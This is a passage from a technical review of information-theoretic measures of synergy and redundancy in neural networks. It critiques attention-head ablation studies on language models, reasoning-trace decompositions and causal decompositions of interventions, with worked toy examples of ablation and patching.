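| Noise added to weights, MATH | most synergistic 25% | random units, most redundant units | largest drop in accuracy |
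| Reinforcement learning, MATH | most synergistic 50% of heads | random half, most redundant half | highest accuracy |
| Supervised fine-tuning, MATH | most synergistic 50% of heads | random half, most redundant half | no significant difference |

The ablation experiment compared the next-token probabilities of the intact and ablated models after the same text. This comparison detects any change, including a harmless switch to a synonym, so it doesn't measure damage. The noise experiment is more informative because it counts wrong answers. Disturbing the redundant heads in that experiment did the least harm, even less than disturbing random ones. Zhang and colleagues found the same order when they removed heads from Gemma 3 12B and tested it on GSM8K.

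The fine-tuning experiments used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with five runs per group. In reinforcement learning, the model tries problems and learns from which attempts succeed, while supervised fine-tuning trains it to reproduce worked solutions. Training the synergistic half of the heads with reinforcement learning gave a Hedges' $g$ of about 1.4 compared with training random heads and 5.0 compared with training redundant heads. Hedges' $g$ is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread between runs, with a correction for small samples.

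With five runs per group, a $g$ of 1.4 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.04 and a 95% interval from roughly 0 to 2.8, so the advantage over random heads is uncertain. If the spread was similar in all three groups, random heads beat redundant heads by a $g$ of about 3.6. Most of the larger effect would then come from the redundant half learning badly, and only a modest part from the synergistic half learning well. The reported score for each run is also the best of six checkpoints on the same benchmark, which can favour the group whose scores fluctuate most.

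Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues explain the null result by citing evidence that supervised fine-tuning encourages memorisation, which any heads could support. They didn't test this explanation in their own runs. The two experiments also used different training data, and five runs per group could easily miss a moderate difference. Riedl and Rosas suggest that synergistic representations need reinforcement to unlock them, but results from one small model are weak evidence for this.

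### Random heads and layer depth

The random heads came from the whole model, while the synergistic ones came mostly from the middle layers, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a head's synergy from the effect of its depth. Removing the synergistic heads also concentrates the damage in fewer layers. If the most synergistic quarter of heads all lay in the middle half of the layers, those layers would lose half their heads, whereas a random choice would take about a quarter of the heads from each layer.

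A better control would match depth by removing a less synergistic head from the same layer for each synergistic head removed. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues describe no such control. Zhang and colleagues left out the first and last layers, which helps a little, but their random heads still came from all the layers in between.

Heads within a layer differ enough to make the matched test worthwhile. *HydraHead* (2026) compared all 448 heads of Qwen3-1.7B and found that most layers contain at least one pair with nearly unrelated outputs. Several layers contained both heads critical for long texts and heads the model could do without. The main examples were the last nine of the model's 28 layers, where the synergy ranking suggests that heads should be mainly redundant.

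Depth may not explain the result, though. Several studies have found that models can lose middle layers with little harm. If middle heads are generally the least important, choosing them should have made the synergistic group look less important than the random one, but it looked more important. The ranking may well identify important heads, but it is still unclear what it measures.

### What the length of a vector leaves out

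The length of a head's output vector measures how strongly the head responds, but not what the output represents. Suppose a head outputs one vector when the answer is "Paris" and an equally long vector in another direction when the answer is "Rome". The output distinguishes the two answers, but its length is the same for both, so the analysis finds no information in it. Conversely, two heads that represent unrelated things can have output lengths that rise and fall together, for example because both respond weakly at punctuation.

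The length is also recorded before the output weights are applied, and those weights determine how much of the vector reaches the rest of the model. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't capture a vector's content. This limitation matters a great deal for a claim about integrating information, because a model would have to integrate that content.

### Self-prediction and the redundancy function

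The targets are the heads' own next lengths, so the analysis doesn't measure information about the answer, or even about the next token. It also shares a problem with the brain study: MMI finds synergy between unrelated signals that each predict only themselves. Varley (2024), in *Considering dynamical synergy and integrated information*, also concluded that synergy based on MMI cannot distinguish an integrated system from a disconnected one whose parts are autocorrelated, meaning that each resembles its own recent past.

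For two unrelated attention heads, MMI synergy depends only on the less predictable one. A head's average synergy therefore depends on how predictable its own length is, so the heads with the most predictable lengths rank as the most synergistic.

Correlation between heads changes this only slightly. If each head provides $a$ bits about its own next length and $g$ bits about the other's, and neither influences the other, the formulas for correlated brain signals give

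$$(S\to S)-(R\to R)=(2a-g)-g=2(a-g)$$

Zhang and colleagues based their score on this difference, which is large when each head's activity predicts its own later activity much better than that of other heads. Middle layers might score highly simply because their heads follow information that can persist for many tokens, such as the topic of a text or the state of a calculation. The lengths of their output vectors would then be steadier than those in the first layers, which process the current token, and the last layers, which prepare the next one, since both change at every step. Training could also make middle layers steadier in this way, so the Pythia result doesn't rule out this explanation.

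It isn't entirely clear which redundancy function the study used. The methods section gives the formula for $I_{\min}$, but Riedl and Rosas say the study used MMI, and Rosas is an author of both papers. MMI seems more likely because Zhang and colleagues report using the public ΦID software with MMI and a Gaussian model.

The choice between MMI and $I_{\min}$ probably matters little for the ranking. For two unrelated Gaussian signals whose successive values correlate at 0.9, MMI gives 2.40 bits of synergy. Using $I_{\min}$ for the ordinary redundancies would reduce this to 1.65 bits. In both cases synergy increases with self-prediction, so the order of unrelated heads would stay the same. A measure that gives unrelated heads no synergy could produce a very different ranking.

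A researcher could easily test whether interaction explains the middle layers' high scores, without a new measure, by pairing one head's lengths on one prompt with another head's lengths on a different prompt. This would preserve each head's self-prediction but destroy any interaction at particular tokens. If the middle layers still scored highest, interaction couldn't be the reason. Riedl and Rosas themselves advise comparing pairwise head rankings with a null model and ruling out autocorrelation.

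Even when units interact, observed synergy can be misleading. *Simple physical systems as a reference for multivariate information dynamics* (2025) examined simulated random walkers that pull on one another. In data from unperturbed walkers, stronger coupling lowered both synergy and redundancy. But when the simulation perturbed the walkers, synergy as a share of the total information rose with coupling, as expected from a measure of integration.

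### Models that can lose their middle layers

The claim that middle layers perform essential integration must be reconciled with the results of removing them. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues cite work showing that models can learn to skip middle layers and that many layers are more redundant than expected. *INCRT* (2026) cites findings that Llama-2-70B can lose up to half its attention layers without significant degradation, and that an older translation model lost 38 of its 48 heads with a drop of only 0.15 points on a standard translation score.

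Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues reply that these studies may have used tasks that require little integration. Middle layers could be dispensable for simple tasks but essential for difficult reasoning. Zhang and colleagues cite some support for this. Performance on GSM8K and MATH is more sensitive to interventions on layers than performance on many other benchmarks.

The reply is hard to reconcile with the first ablation experiment. Four of its six prompt categories contained simple questions, such as how many apples remain if you give away 5 of 15, yet removing synergistic heads still changed the output more than removing random ones. The two findings can both be true if the model mostly changed its wording and still answered correctly. Scoring the answers to those same prompts would test this explanation.

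The experiments also differ in method. Pruning removes a component, while adding noise to its weights can send misleading signals to every later layer. A direct test of the reply would remove the same middle layers and compare the model's performance on two equally difficult sets of questions, only one of which requires combining several facts. MATH alone can't provide this comparison, because a model may fail difficult problems after any serious damage.

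Zhang and colleagues offer separate evidence that middle layers represent general relations. They gave models sequences that follow the same rule in different words, such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil". A simple classifier trained to recognise the rule in one vocabulary worked best on the other when it used the changes that middle layers made to the model's internal state. The words themselves became harder to recover at similar depths. We can infer little about the synergy score from this, because the researchers compared layers and didn't test whether the high-scoring heads within a layer contribute more.

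### Other measurements of heads

*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) measured synergy from interventions and used the model's performance as the target. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". The analysis covered ten GPT-2 heads that earlier work had linked to this task.

Induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, and heads that suppress the repeated name had the strongest synergy, at 0.383, and a redundancy of only 0.003. Induction heads and heads that detect duplicate words had no synergy and a redundancy of 0.226, so one type could partly replace the other. Three heads had almost no effect when patched individually but contributed in pairs. Two of them are in layers 9 and 10 of 12, close to the output. Results from one task and ten hand-picked heads can't refute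 a general pattern, but they suggest that heads outside the middle layers can jointly contribute to an answer.

*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) reports redundancy among triples of heads in GPT-2's first layer, and nearly identical mutual information of 6.215 between all pairs in BERT's. Both results seem to support the claim that early layers are redundant, but the uniform values in BERT may reflect the number of samples. The natural logarithm of 500 is 6.215, and any two heads would have exactly this mutual information in a sample of 500 inputs if each gave a different output every time, even if they had nothing else in common.

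### Decomposing the text of a reasoning trace

Another approach takes the steps of a model's written reasoning as sources and the final answer as the target. Halder, Zhang and Dutta (2026), in *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, used this to find steps that repeat earlier work. One source is the current step and the other is all the text before it. Their repetition index subtracts the step's larger new contribution from its redundancy:

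$$\text{Step-RRI}=R-\eta\,\max(U_{\text{step}},S),\qquad \eta\ge1$$

A positive value indicates that the step is repetitive. For example, suppose the task is to calculate $3x+2y$. The steps "$3x$" and "$2y$" are informative together, but a later step that calculates the same sum again adds no information.

Probabilities cannot be estimated from a single trace, so Halder and colleagues had another language model rewrite each problem and its solution with different numbers, up to 50 times. They converted every step into a vector, grouped the vectors into ten clusters and applied BROJA.

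On a benchmark with labelled redundant steps, the index was right 61.9% of the time, compared with 51.6% for similarity between the vectors and 48.4% for a measure of information gain. An accuracy of 62% is still too low to rely on for judging individual steps.

The small number of samples is a serious weakness. Ten clusters for each of the two sources and for the answer give 1,000 possible combinations, but there are only 50 examples. If all three variables were unrelated and every cluster equally common, the estimated joint information would average about 2.8 bits out of a possible 3.3, although the true value would be zero. Halder and colleagues varied the number of clusters on one problem and found that the largest atom stayed the same, but they had generated 1,000 examples for that problem.

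They also counted the repetitive steps in each trace and found more of them in longer traces, with rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.95 on GSM8K for three models. This is weak evidence that repetition makes traces long. A longer trace usually has more steps that the index could mark, so even random marking would tend to produce a positive correlation. Averaging traces of similar length before calculating the correlation increases it further. The share of repetitive steps would be a better measure than the count.

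The same concern applies to their fine-tuning experiment, which trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on traces with different average counts. Training on traces with more repetition led to longer answers (correlation 0.98) with similar accuracy. Choosing the shorter of two traces might work equally well, and comparing the two methods would show whether the decomposition adds anything.

Because another model wrote the variants, the atoms describe the structure of one solution with its numbers changed. They don't show how the original model would reason about those numbers or what its heads were doing. A step that checks an earlier result counts as repetitive even if checking prevents mistakes.

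### Synergy as a criterion for emergence

Riedl and Rosas use the synergistic core as one of three examples in an argument about emergence. Researchers often call a capability emergent when a whole system seems to do more than its parts. Riedl and Rosas propose that a system's behaviour is emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about task-relevant outcomes. This criterion makes claims of emergence easier to test because researchers have to specify the parts, the target and the redundancy function.

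As a necessary condition this is reasonable, but synergy alone is too easy to find. One of their tests takes a property $V$ of the whole system and subtracts what each part predicts about it from what it predicts about itself:

$$\Psi=I(V_t;V_{t+1})-\sum_k I(X_{k,t};V_{t+1})$$

A positive value is supposed to indicate emergence. In an earlier study, Riedl used this test on groups of ten AI agents whose guesses had to add up to a hidden number. The agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low, and $V$ was the group's error.

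Suppose ten agents never interact, and each one's guesses are Gaussian with a correlation of 0.9 from one round to the next. The current total then provides 1.20 bits of information about the next total, while each individual guess provides 0.061 bits. $\Psi$ is therefore about 0.59 bits, even though the total is only a sum of unrelated guesses. Riedl's study compared its results with null models, including one for autocorrelation, and most of the support for its claim comes from those comparisons.

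Riedl and Rosas recommend showing that interaction produced the synergy, and warn that synergy in observed data differs from synergy under intervention. They nevertheless describe the core as causally necessary for capabilities that require integration. The ablations show that certain heads matter, but not that they matter because of their synergy. To show that, an experiment would have to change how heads interact while leaving each head's own contribution intact.

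One of their predictions is that each step of a reasoning model will show less synergy than a step of a standard model, because a model that reasons in writing can spread the work of combining information over many tokens. They propose testing this by comparing the two models' synergy–redundancy ranks. This can't work for a model as a whole, because the same heads are ranked for both synergy and redundancy, so the average difference between the ranks is always zero. The comparison would need the amounts of synergy in bits, corrected for how well each head predicts itself.

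## Two identical units, different readouts: shared information and the effect of ablation

Ablating the most synergistic attention heads changed the output of language models more than ablating random heads, but that didn't show whether synergy was the reason. A network with two hidden units shows that ablation can have different effects even when the units carry the same information. Suppose both units always equal the label $Y$, a fair bit. Each unit provides 1 bit about the label, and so do both together, so every decomposition without negative atoms gives 1 bit of redundancy and no unique or synergistic information. Whether the network still works after one unit is ablated depends on its readout, the rule that turns the units' values into an output.

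### Three readouts of the same units

An OR readout outputs 1 if at least one unit is 1, an AND readout outputs 1 only if both are, and a third readout copies unit 1 and does not use unit 2. All three always give the right label while the network is intact. The table shows their accuracy after units are ablated (set to zero). The interaction effect is the accuracy lost by ablating both units minus the sum of the losses from ablating each one alone.

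| Readout | Unit 1 set to 0 | Unit 2 set to 0 | Both set to 0 | Interaction effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 100% | 100% | 50% | +0.5 |
| AND | 50% | 50% | 50% | −0.5 |
| Unit 1 only | 50% | 100% | 50% | 0 |

Whether a network is causally redundant depends on how units are ablated. When ablated units are set to 0, only the OR network is causally redundant, since its output survives the loss of either unit but not of both. When they are set to 1, OR and AND swap results. When each ablated unit instead takes its value from a randomly chosen input, OR and AND both lose 25 points of accuracy with one unit ablated and 50 with two, and the interaction effect is zero for all three readouts.

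In the intact network, the two units are always both off or both on, and all three readouts give the same output in each case. The readouts differ only when one unit is on and the other is off, which requires an intervention. The joint distribution of units and label is therefore the same in all three networks, so it can't determine whether the units are causally redundant. Using the network's output as the target doesn't help, because the output always equals the label. Liardi and colleagues make the general point that different mechanisms can produce the same probabilities, in which case statistics alone can't distinguish them.

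Ordinary training doesn't favor any of these readouts either, because none of them makes errors. Dropout, which sometimes silences a unit during training, favors the OR readout over the AND readout because losing a unit causes errors in the AND network but not in the OR network.

### What the observed data guarantee

Observed data can't show that a network will use a spare copy, but they can show that no copy exists. Gutknecht and colleagues prove this for any ablation that replaces source $X_i$ with a value $\xi$ independent of the sources and the target. Zero, the unit's average and a random draw from other inputs all qualify. After the ablation, the uncertainty about the target is

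$$H(Y|X_{-i},\xi)=H(Y|X_{-i})=H(Y|X)+I(X_i;Y|X_{-i})$$

The first equality holds because $\xi$ is independent of everything else, so it adds nothing to the information in the surviving sources. The second is the definition of conditional mutual information. The last term is the information lost, and dividing it by the joint information gives the unit's contribution to the average degree of vulnerability. No later processing can recover the lost information, so scaling up the surviving activations to compensate doesn't help.

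The information lost also sets a minimum error rate. Suppose there are $M$ possible labels and the ablated network is wrong with probability $P$. Someone who sees its answer could find the true label by learning whether the answer is wrong and, if so, which of the other $M-1$ labels is right. On average this takes at most

$$\varphi(P)=P\log_2\frac1P+(1-P)\log_2\frac1{1-P}+P\log_2(M-1)$$

bits. The network computes its answer from the ablated units, so the answer can't leave less uncertainty about the label than those units do. It follows that

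$$\varphi(P)\ge H(Y|X)+I(X_i;Y|X_{-i})$$

Since $\varphi$ rises until $P$ reaches the error rate of random guessing, this gives a lower limit on $P$. With ten equally common digits and a layer that determines the digit, losing 1 bit means an error rate of at least 13.5%. For a loss of 0.1 bits, the minimum is only 0.9%, so the limit is weak for the small losses typical of a robust layer. Gutknecht and colleagues derive a similar limit for the failure of a randomly chosen unit, using $\bar v/n$ times the joint information as the loss.

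The limit is strongest for a parity pair, two independent fair bits whose XOR is the label. Ablating either one removes the full bit of information about the label and forces an error rate of 50%, even after retraining the readout. Ablating one of the two identical units loses no information, so the limit is zero. This is consistent with both the OR network's perfect accuracy and the AND network's 50% accuracy.

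The limit applies to the error after ablation, not to the change in error that the ablation causes. Suppose a network contains a parity pair but has never learned to combine the two bits, and always answers 0. It is wrong half the time both before and after the ablation. Together the two units carried a full bit about the label, but losing one of them does not increase the error because the network never used that information.

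### Information lost and decoder mismatch

For log loss, there is an exact account of the damage. Log loss, or cross-entropy, is the average of $-\log_2 q$, where $q$ is the probability that the network gives to the true label. Let $p$ be the best probability anyone could give from the same units. Writing $-\log_2 q=-\log_2 p+\log_2(p/q)$ and averaging splits the loss into the unavoidable uncertainty about the label and a mismatch $D$, which is zero only if the network's probabilities are the best possible. Doing this for the ablated and the intact network and subtracting gives

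$$\Delta\text{loss}_i=I(X_i;Y|X_{-i})+(D_i-D_{\text{intact}})$$

The first term is the information lost. The second is the change in decoder mismatch, which arises because the later layers still process their input as if the unit were unchanged. In the examples below, an experimenter sets one unit to zero. The network always gives its answer a probability of 99%, except in the last row.

| Units and readout | Added loss (bits) | Information lost | Change in mismatch |
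|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies, OR | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two copies, AND | 3.31 | 0 | 3.31 |
| Parity pair, XOR | 3.31 | 1 | 2.31 |
| Parity pair, always 50:50 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Ablation adds exactly the same loss to the AND network and the XOR network, but for different reasons. After the ablation, the AND network confidently answers 0 every time, although unit 2 still determines the label, so a new readout could remove all the added loss. In the XOR network, a new readout could remove only 2.31 bits of it. The two terms cancel in the last row because that network always guesses 50:50 and so never used the information that the ablation removed.

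### A lesion test in the digit classifier

Gutknecht and colleagues tested whether a neuron's vulnerability, the information lost without it, predicts how much test accuracy drops when the neuron is set to zero. They used the digit classifier with three layers of five neurons and zeroed each of the 150 neurons in ten trained networks, one at a time. The rank correlation between vulnerability and the drop in accuracy was 0.72 across all neurons, and 0.47, 0.61 and 0.83 within the first, second and third layers.

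These correlations compare well with those of five other measures that Gutknecht and colleagues tried: the sizes of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, two statistics of its activity, and a gradient-based score common in pruning. None of the five had a significant correlation in all three layers. The size of the incoming weights, for instance, had correlations of 0.36, −0.25 and 0.27.

In layers trained with dropout, where vulnerability was close to zero, silencing a neuron reduced accuracy by less than 0.3% on average, compared with 2.8–16.9% in the standard networks. The result fits the theory, but dropout changes both terms in the equation for the added loss. It spreads information so that no single neuron is essential, and it also trains the later layers to work when a neuron is set to zero. In the standard networks, neurons never output zero in normal operation, because their eight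 levels are evenly spaced between −1 and 1. Some of the difference may therefore come from decoder mismatch, which could be measured by fitting a new readout to the lesioned standard networks.

Proca and colleagues had earlier linked the damage from lesioning a neuron to its average pairwise synergy with other neurons. Gutknecht and colleagues object that a neuron can have high pairwise synergy even when the rest of the layer preserves all its information. For example, a layer could contain a parity pair and a copy of each bit. In four of the six possible pairs, the two units provide one bit of synergy and no information individually. But removing any one unit loses no information, because its copy remains.

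### Other information measures as predictors of damage

The first comparisons of this kind used the information in single neurons. In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) ranked neurons by their mutual information with the class label, then ablated them cumulatively, starting with either the lowest-ranked or the highest-ranked. They averaged the results over 35 to 50 networks per setting, trained on digits, clothing or small photographs.

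When Amjad and colleagues ranked all the neurons in a network trained on digits together, removing the least informative ones did more harm than removing random ones. When they ranked each layer separately in networks with ReLU units, removing the more informative neurons generally did more harm. They identify this as Simpson's paradox, in which pooling groups reverses the trend within them. Deeper neurons had more information about the class but also more redundancy, so the network could do without many of them. The least informative neurons were mostly in the first layer, which extracts the general features that later neurons need.

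Redundancy also weakened the relation within layers between a neuron's information and the damage caused by ablating it. In the fourth hidden layer of the photograph networks, about 100 of the most informative neurons were enough for full performance, but Amjad and colleagues had to remove about 250 to destroy the network's ability to classify. Ablating neurons one at a time would not reveal this redundancy. Amjad and colleagues cite an experiment by Meyes and colleagues in which ablating two neurons together often did more damage than the sum of the two single ablations, a positive interaction effect like the one in the OR network. The relation between information and damage was weak for sigmoid units and for networks trained with batch normalisation, so it doesn't hold generally, even within a layer.

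Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues (2021), in *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?*, used a measure that also detects synergy. The flow of information about a message $M$ through unit $i$ is

$$F_M(i)=\max_A I(M;X_i|X_A)$$

where $A$ can be any set of other units in the same layer, including none. Each half of a parity pair has a flow of 1 bit, because the other half makes it informative. Each of two identical units also has a flow of 1 bit, although its vulnerability is zero. Flow therefore measures how much a unit could contribute in the most favourable company, while vulnerability measures what it still contributes when every other unit is available.

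Venkatesh and colleagues gave two counterexamples to show that information flow doesn't always predict the effect of an intervention. A unit may carry plenty of information about $M$ but have outgoing weights of zero, so removing it changes nothing. Conversely, a unit $W$ may be unrelated to $M$ but act as a gate. Suppose $M$ is a fair bit, $W$ is 0 or −2 with equal probability, and the next unit outputs $M+W$ if this is positive and zero otherwise. The output then provides 0.311 bits about $M$. Setting $W$ to zero makes the output equal to $M$ and raises this to 1 bit, although no information about $M$ flowed through $W$.

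They trained 100 small networks, each with three hidden neurons, on artificial data with a label and a protected attribute such as sex. They scored each connection by multiplying the size of its weight by its unit's flow. Cutting higher-scoring connections tended to change accuracy or bias more, but a straight-line fit explained little of the variation, and part of the relation may come from the weights alone. Weakening the parts of the network with the most information about the protected attribute relative to the label reduced bias by almost 10 percentage points and accuracy by only 2.

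Census data gave a similar pattern, but in a digit network with five hidden layers of six neurons, the scores predicted the effects of single cuts very poorly. Venkatesh and colleagues answer yes to the question in their title, which seems fair if "suggest" means producing a shortlist to test. Their results don't support using flow in place of an intervention.

### Information that reaches a choice

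Neuroscientists may decode a stimulus from neurons whose information the animal does not use to decide what to do. Intersection information is meant to count only stimulus information that also appears in the animal's choice. *Quantifying how much sensory information in a neural code is relevant for behavior* (Pica, Piasini and colleagues, 2017) uses PID to define it as the smaller of two redundancies: the information that the stimulus and the neural activity share about the choice, and the information that the neural activity and the choice share about the stimulus.

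For an artificial network, the stimulus can be the label and the choice can be the output. If a network always outputs 0, its units have no intersection information, however much information they carry about the label. A unit that drives the output but carries no information about the label also has none. Intersection information therefore avoids some of the misleading cases that arise when the target is the label alone.

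Intersection information doesn't solve the problem of identical units. In all three readouts, the label, each unit and the output are the same bit, so each unit has 1 bit of intersection information. This is true even of unit 2 under the readout that copies unit 1 and doesn't use unit 2. The measure can show that information in a unit agrees with the output, but not that the information reached the output from that unit. Qin and colleagues therefore use separate tests for the information in an attention head and the head's effect.

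### Decomposing the effects of interventions

Jansma's decomposition of causal effects starts from the largest change in the average output that someone can cause by setting a group of variables $A$:

$$E(A)=\max_{a,a'}\left(\mathbb E[Y|do(A{=}a)]-\mathbb E[Y|do(A{=}a')]\right)$$

Here $do(A{=}a)$ means that an experimenter fixes $A$ at $a$, and $Y$ is the output. The redundant effect of a collection of groups is the smallest effect of any group in it. The same subtraction as in PID then gives the atoms.

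Take an OR gate whose inputs are independent and equal 1 with probability $p$. Setting one input to 1 always turns the output on. Setting it to 0 leaves the output equal to the other input, which is on with probability $p$. The effect of either input is therefore $1-p$. Setting both inputs can change the output from 0 to 1, so the joint effect is 1. The decomposition gives

$$R=1-p,\qquad U_1=U_2=0,\qquad S=1-(1-p)=p$$

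When $p$ is small, the other input is usually off, and an experimenter can turn the output on with either input. When $p$ is large, the experimenter usually has to control both inputs to turn the output off. For AND, the values of $R$ and $S$ swap.

Redundancy here means that either input can change the output, which is different from the network still working after it loses a unit. The two identical units are an example of this difference. If an experimenter sets one of them, the other still follows the label, so the other is on half the time. Both the OR and the AND network then have a redundant effect of 0.5 and a synergistic effect of 0.5. The decomposition does distinguish the readout that copies unit 1, since that unit gets a unique effect of 1. But it can't distinguish OR from AND, because it includes only the size of the largest change and not which setting caused it.

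The objection to MMI also applies here, because this decomposition also takes a minimum. If the output is the sum of two bits, each bit can change it by 1 and both together can change it by 2. Most people would say that each bit has its own effect, but the decomposition gives 1 unit of redundancy and 1 of synergy. Jansma acknowledges that critics consider MMI too simple, and invites other definitions.

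He also states that the atoms can't be negative. This is true for independent inputs but can fail when units share a cause, as units in a network usually do. Suppose units 2 and 3 copy the same fair input bit, and the output is 1 if unit 1 is on and units 2 and 3 agree. Setting unit 1 changes the output by 1, because the other two always agree. Setting unit 2 as well makes it disagree with unit 3 half the time, so setting both can change the average output by at most 0.5. When only unit 2 is set, the average output is the same for either value. The synergy of units 1 and 2 is therefore 0.5 − 1 = −0.5.

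Jansma also tested the method on a small language model that rates the sentiment of a sentence. He added words to phrases such as "this movie is" and measured the effect on the model's positivity score. For this test he kept the sign of each effect, so negative values mean more negative sentiment. Across 25 base phrases, "horribly bad" had strong negative redundancy, because both words lower the score. "Really bad" had a strong unique effect from "bad". "Not bad" had positive synergy and some negative redundancy, since each word lowers the score on its own.

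Invented scores illustrate how the last result arises. If "not" lowers the score by 2, "bad" lowers it by 3 and "not bad" raises it by 1, the redundancy is −2, the unique effect of "bad" is −1 and the synergy is +4. The results match what a reader would expect, but they come from three hand-picked word pairs. They also describe the effects of input words, not of units inside the model.

### Whether an observational split can be causal

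Jansma developed his method partly in response to *Decomposing causality into its synergistic, unique, and redundant components* by Martínez-Sánchez, Arranz and Lozano-Durán (2024). Their method, SURD, splits the uncertainty about a variable's next state into redundant, unique and synergistic information from the observed past, plus a "causality leak" for everything unobserved. They call these parts causal although the method uses no interventions. They argue that interventions can be expensive, unethical or impossible (as with the stock market of 2008), and may force a system out of its natural state.

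Jansma replies that a causal measure must involve interventions. He also objects that SURD leaves out redundancy between groups of sources, such as information available from either source 3 alone or sources 1 and 2 together. With three sources, SURD has 11 parts instead of 18. These must still add up to the total, so some of them mix different kinds of information.

Martínez-Sánchez and colleagues tested SURD on 17 cases, including predator–prey models and turbulent flows. SURD's links agreed with the dependencies they expected, while four older methods each failed on several cases. But one case has the same weakness as the two identical units. Two variables there are always equal and jointly influence a third, and SURD reports redundant causality. It would report this even if only one of the two had any influence, because the data would be the same.

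A follow-up paper, *Observational causality by states and interaction type for scientific discovery* (Martínez-Sánchez and Lozano-Durán, 2025), adds the word "observational" and calculates the parts separately for each state of the system. One of its illustrations treats a low reading on a pressure sensor as causal for rain because the reading makes rain more likely. This is useful for forecasting, but pushing the needle down by hand wouldn't bring rain. Jansma is right about the word "causal" here, and "directed prediction" would be a more accurate name for what SURD measures.

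Martínez-Sánchez and Lozano-Durán warn that an intervention can push a system off its natural attractor, the set of states it normally visits. Ablating one of two identical units does this, and the result then depends on how the readout responds when the units differ, which never happens in normal operation. Testing that unfamiliar state is the purpose of the experiment if the question is what happens when a unit fails, but the result may be an artefact if the question is what the unit does in normal operation.

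### Patched values and layers that compensate

Activation patching gives a unit a value it takes on other inputs, but the resulting combination of values across units can still be one that no input produces. The direction of the patch also matters. In the OR network, copying a 1 into either unit when the label is 0 changes the answer, but copying a 0 into either unit when the label is 1 doesn't. In the AND network, only copying a 0 when the label is 1 changes the answer. Averaging the two directions hides this difference, so experimenters should report them separately.

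Patching can also break the assumption behind the limit on errors, which is that the new value is independent of the target. This happens if the experimenter always patches in a value from an input with the opposite label. A readout that copies the unit is then wrong every time, but no information is lost, because reversing the value recovers the label.

Later layers can compensate for an ablation through a mechanism that does not show up in the observed data. For example, a network could have the two copies and a backup unit that passes on unit 2's value only when unit 1 is off. The output is 1 if unit 1 or the backup is on. In the intact network, unit 1 is off only when unit 2 is also off, so the backup is always zero. It therefore carries no information, and ablating it alone has no effect. But if unit 1 is set to zero, the backup starts to follow unit 2 and the output stays correct.

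Something similar happens in language models. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 picks the right name to complete a sentence. When they removed the heads that normally copy this name to the output, other heads that had contributed little took over much of the copying. Venkatesh and colleagues weakened the parts of their small networks with the most information about the label relative to the protected attribute. Accuracy at first held steady while bias increased, and they suspected that units that were more biased had compensated.

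Because other units can compensate for an ablated one, the calculation of information lost must include every surviving source that can still affect the output. In a simple feedforward network, these sources are the rest of the layer. In a transformer, each layer adds its result to a running total that later layers also receive, so information can bypass the layer. Counting only the other heads in the same layer could therefore make a head look more essential than it is.

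### Combining the two kinds of measurement

A single experiment can combine the two kinds of measurement. For each unit in a layer, a researcher would calculate how much information the layer would lose without it, ablate it, and then fit a new readout to the remaining units. The new readout estimates how much of the damage a different readout could have avoided.

| | Little damage | Much damage |
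|---|---|---|
| **Little information lost** | the network uses what remains, or never needed the unit | the readout can't use what remains, or the replacement value misleads it |
| **Much information lost** | the network wasn't using the information | the network probably relied on the unit, but some damage may still be mismatch |

Ablating pairs of units separates the two explanations in the top left cell. If removing either unit alone is harmless but removing both is harmful, each can substitute for the other. If removing both is also harmless, the network may need neither, or it may have a third copy. The experiment should use several replacement values for the ablated units, since a single value could make an OR network look like an AND network. It should also compare units within the same layer, or at least match them by depth.

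A layer of a thousand units has 499,500 pairs, so testing every pair takes a lot of compute. Observation can narrow the search, as Venkatesh and colleagues recommend for brain experiments, where each intervention is costly and may be irreversible. In a network, the natural candidates are pairs with high mutual information and high redundancy about the label.

Such a shortlist would miss the backup unit, which is inactive until another unit fails. To find such units, a researcher can record the activations again after each ablation and look for units that have become informative. Ablating those units while the first one is still missing would test whether they keep the output correct.
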